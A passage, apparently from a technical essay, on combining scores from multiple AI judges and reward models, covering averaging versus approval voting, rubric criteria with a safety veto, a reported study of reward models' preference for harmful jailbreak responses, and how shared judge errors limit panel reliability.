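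| Rankings (Borda mean rule) | 1, 4, −5, 0 | 0 | 1 and 2, with 4 tied |
| Yes or no at each model's mean | 1, 2, 0, 2 | 1.25 | 2 and 4 |

Model C determines the first result because its scores are widely spread. If its scale had a tenth of the range, its scores would be 3, 0, 0.2 and 0, and averaging the raw scores would accept responses 1, 2 and 4. The results of the other three methods would not change. The effect of scale matters most for AI judges, since the developer who writes the instructions can choose a scale from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100.

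Bradley–Terry scores have a common unit in principle, because a given difference between two scores always predicts the same win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model to argue for averaging. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and the paper concludes that only an affine combination (a weighted sum of rewards plus a constant) leads to the same best policy no matter which of these functions a developer starts from.

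Scores in a common unit can still have unequal influence on the average. If 90% of raters prefer one response to another, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points, and if 60% do, it is 0.41. A model trained on an easy question such as spelling will therefore have more influence than one trained on a contested question such as political fairness, unless the developer changes the weights.

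Converting scores to yes or no also has drawbacks. Model C's 30 counts for no more than model A's 3, yet if C is the only model that can run the code in a response, its very high score may be the best evidence available. Conversion can also exaggerate small differences. If a model scores four responses 5, 5, 5 and 4.9, the 4.9 becomes a no, just as a 0 would. And if C had given response 1 a score of 3 instead of 30, its mean would have fallen to 1.25, and its unchanged score for response 3 would also have become a yes.

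Duddy and colleagues' theorem requires ballots that approve some responses and reject others. The conversion produces such a ballot whenever a model's scores differ, although the developer must decide how to mark a score exactly at the mean. In a safety check, every response may be dangerous, so each judge should instead compare each response with a fixed standard and give its own yes or no.

Training a single reward model on pooled comparisons can also reverse a unanimous preference, and combining separate models avoids this problem. If every model scores x above z, then x has a higher average score and at least as many approvals, though the approval counts may tie. This guarantee covers only the models' scores, and each model may misrepresent its raters' preferences.

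### When the voters are criteria

Raters can be criteria as well as people. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle in a written set of guidelines, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that compares responses. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant here than with human raters, because a few principles may well all agree on a comparison, while many people rarely do. Violating it would mean giving a less helpful and more toxic response the higher reward.

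AI judges often mark a response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and report the share it meets, which is the approval count divided by the number of criteria. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, one of them safety, and four responses meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of them. The first response fails only on safety, and the others pass on safety. The average is 3, so the mean rule accepts the unsafe response, ties on the next two and rejects the last. Majority rule also accepts the unsafe response, because it meets most of the criteria.

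The problem is that cancellation requires giving the criteria equal weight. Most developers would rather give safety a veto, even though this violates cancellation. Cancellation is more attractive when aggregating across people than across criteria, because people, unlike criteria, have a claim to equal treatment.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what can happen when training mixes criteria. In the public dataset they used, raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and the others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, with nothing in the combined data to indicate which criterion applied to each pair. They then measured how often each model gave the higher score to the harmful response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about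 which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness almost as well as the specialised one, but it preferred the harmful response about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. The researchers attribute this to the combined model weighing the two criteria by Borda count, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous question can still get a high score.

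For the last row, they trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Disagreement between criteria makes the range wider. They then judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which only 1% of the predicted scores fall below. This cautious scoring works much like a veto, because one plausible bad score is enough to give a response a low value. Without it, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary combined model. Even with it, the model did so far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. A developer who knows which criterion each rater applied can train separate models and make safety a condition, instead of trying to recover the criteria from the disagreement.

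### Errors that judges share

Developers add judges to a panel in the hope that their errors will offset each other, but this works only for errors that the judges don't share. Suppose each of m judges makes errors with the same variance, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error, as a fraction of one judge's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m.

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows.

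| Error correlation | 3 judges | 14 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last row uses the lowest correlation that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reported for juries of a single Qwen3 model. Fourteen such judges are barely more reliable than one. Different models can share errors too. For example, most of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges approved invalid feedback.

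Subtracting the batch average removes general leniency but not a shared bias towards one kind of response. Suppose every judge scores long responses two points too high. If half the batch is long, each long response gains one point relative to the average and each short one loses a point. Turning the scores into yes-or-no votes doesn't help, because judges with the same bias cast the same votes, and a unanimous panel may look certain when all its members have made the same mistake.

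The four-response example raises this problem, since models A and B give identical scores. If they reached those scores independently, two models disagree with one. If B is a slightly altered copy of A, the panel has only two opinions, so A and B should share one vote. The approval counts then become 1, 1, 0 and 1, averaging 0.75, and the mean rule accepts responses 1, 2 and 4. The verdict on response 1 therefore depends on how the developer made the models, which nobody can tell from the scores.

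Splitting a vote between copies also makes the panel more accurate. Suppose two judges always make the same error and a third, equally accurate, errs independently. With equal weights, the variance of the panel's error is (2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.56 times that of a single judge. If the two copies split one vote, so that together they have half the weight, it falls to 0.50 times. Procaccia and colleagues use weights in a similar way for copied responses.

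Agreement alone is poor evidence that two judges are copies, because accurate judges also agree. Shared mistakes are better evidence. If two judges are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 10%. A developer can distinguish these cases with a few hundred items that people have checked, but not by adding another judge from the same family of models.
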